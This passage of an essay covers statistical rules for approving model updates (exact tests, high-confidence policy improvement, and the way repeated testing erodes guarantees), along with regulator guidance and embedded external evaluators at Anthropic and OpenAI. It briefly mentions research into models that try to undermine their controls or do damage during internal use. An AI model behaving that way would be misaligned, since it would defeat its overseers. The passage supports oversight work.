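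A developer can compare rules by simulating them and measuring the two rates that *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports. The mistake rate is the chance of adopting a policy worse than the current one, and the improvement rate is the chance of adopting a better one. A rule that never approves anything has a mistake rate of zero, so the mistake rate means little without the improvement rate.

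Chen and Li's experiments suggest how much a test can help when many updates are bad. On the banking queries, using their test to decide which updates to adopt gave accuracy 16.8 points higher than adopting every update and 5.4 points higher than adopting none. On word inflection, the advantages were 1.9 and 4.5 points. A developer whose updates rarely do harm would gain less from testing them.

Because an exact test works with whole numbers of repairs and regressions, a p-value cutoff of 0.05 is usually stricter than necessary and approves useless updates less than 5% of the time. Chen and Li calculated that, for a fresh audit with 128 or 167 pairs, the developer can approve any update with a p-value up to 0.057 and still keep false approvals at or below 5%. The developer has to fix this cutoff before seeing the results, and the calculation doesn't apply to reused selection items.

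### The held-out test in high-confidence policy improvement

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, built a similar rule into an algorithm. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, start with records of how existing policies behaved, for example in choosing which advertisement to show each visitor to a website. The user sets a minimum performance and an acceptable error probability δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

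1. Put a fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a single candidate.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit for the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the limit is at least the minimum. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The test set gets most of the records because the guarantee depends on that set. Thomas and colleagues test only one candidate on it because testing two on the same data could double the probability of error, and a real search considers far more.

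The records come from older policies, so the algorithm has to reweight them by importance sampling. A developer who can run a language model on test items doesn't need these weights, but the rest of the procedure still applies.

The search also takes the coming test into account by choosing the policy with the highest predicted performance among those predicted to pass. With few records, this tends to produce a candidate that seems certain to pass and then fails. Thomas and colleagues reduce the problem by restricting how far the candidate can move from the existing policy. With their most cautious confidence limit, this restriction reduced the number of records needed to find an improvement from 900 to 400 in mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

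They also tried two less cautious limits, one based on a t-test and one on a bootstrap. The bootstrap needed the fewest records, as few as 50 in some cases, but its guarantee is approximate. The experiments allowed a 5% error rate, but the algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time in mountain car and never in the other two tasks.

Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues also describe a version that keeps collecting records and testing new candidates. They originally bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything. The actual risk may be lower. It would be at most 64% if the rounds were independent, but Thomas points out that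 they share training data.

For practical use, Thomas and colleagues preferred a version that keeps its old test records even though those records have influenced later candidates. They expected the bias to be small and the extra data to be worth it, and errors were rare in their experiments. A release auditor would have to trust that judgement.

### Medical devices

Companies that make software for marking suspicious areas on medical images are also tempted to reuse test data, because they update the software often and scans with confirmed diagnoses are expensive to collect. In its guidance for such software, first issued in 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discourages testing each new version on the same scans, because repeated testing can tune the software to them.

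For companies that reuse cases anyway, the FDA recommends drawing them at random from a larger database that grows over time, retiring scans from outdated equipment, and setting a small fixed limit on how often each case can be used in a test. The algorithm's developers should see only summary results. The company should log who used the data, under what conditions and with what result.

In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published shared principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to keep training and test data independent, which includes accounting for shared patients, equipment and hospitals. Keeping whole clusters on one side of the split follows the same principle.

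A release rule needs both the FDA's guidance and the algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, because each covers something the other leaves out. The guidance covers who may see the test data and how a company records each use, but it lets the company choose the limit on reuse. The algorithm has an exact error rate for each test, but it doesn't stop its user from running the test again.

### Guidance for general-purpose AI

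Public guidance on language models covers measurement in more detail than release decisions. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 2026 on draft voluntary practices. The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims, according to the news site Executive Gov.

In its report on statistical models, NIST also warns that common methods can misstate the uncertainty in a score. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, using a statistical model that explains each answer by the system's ability and the question's difficulty. This model correctly estimated accuracy on similar questions and quantified the uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. A developer could use such a method to calculate the confidence limit in a release rule, but the method doesn't correct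 for choosing the best of 20 policies or for testing one policy repeatedly.

In July 2026 an international network published guidance on running automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance does not cover red-teaming, building new evaluations or interpreting results, so evaluators can follow it and still have no rule for deciding whether a score is good enough.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a release rule. Companies that sign it commit to running valid, reproducible evaluations, deciding in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and leaving a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment. A confidence limit is one way to set that margin, although the code doesn't specify a confidence level or a number of test items. Signatories also commit to using independent outside evaluators for the most capable models,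 with some exceptions.

The companies' own frameworks combine internal and outside tests. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It says these supplement the evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. For GPT-5, the independent evaluations covered areas such as deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. Testing early gives a company time to fix problems. But if the release rule treats any change as a new candidate, a result for an early checkpoint is not evidence that the released version passes.

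### Who keeps the items

An internal team can keep the held-out items, but outsiders then have to trust the company's count of attempts. A public laboratory could keep them instead. In July 2026, NIST (2026) set out plans for AITE, a programme that tests AI models on data that NIST keeps private. Participation is voluntary, and NIST began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The sample entries in NIST's *AITE Test Results* give the submission date, the version of the test set and a 95% confidence interval, which would all be useful in a record of release tests.

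Secrecy doesn't stop a developer from submitting 20 versions and advertising the best, so the keeper also has to limit submissions or publish all of them.

A third option is to bring outside assessors into the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026, after disagreements over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

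In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Under the terms described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff members work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what information falls into those categories.

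The earlier terms were formally stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions. They had worked only from the company's own report. Deeper access later gave METR more evidence that it couldn't publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

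Redactions need not weaken a release rule much. Readers need the number of candidates and attempts, the number of items, the pass mark and the result to check whether a company followed its rule. These figures reveal little about how a model works, so a company could agree before the test never to redact them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for the others. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for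 OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's work is the closest to checking a release test. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, starting in December. The team can read transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs and run some of its own evaluations on the available models. New items from Transluce could serve as a held-out set. But the team works on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so it would be prudent to treat any item as seen after its first use.

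Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If five internal versions failed a test and OpenAI released the sixth, the public report could cover only the version that passed. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could count the failures.

Assessors also need to find out about unlisted attempts. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have narrow access and can't read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research can talk to approved employees, but it can publish what they reveal only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned three failed runs that were missing from the log and OpenAI declined to confirm them, Apollo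 could disclose that refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it might not be able to report the runs.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to this. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of the promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

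Assessors inside a company can also examine models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint is too late for some risks, because a model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. A developer who accepts this also needs a rule for internal use, with its own threshold and held-out items.

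Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. "This policy's true pass rate is at least 72%" is such a claim if the developer commits to it before anyone runs the test. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
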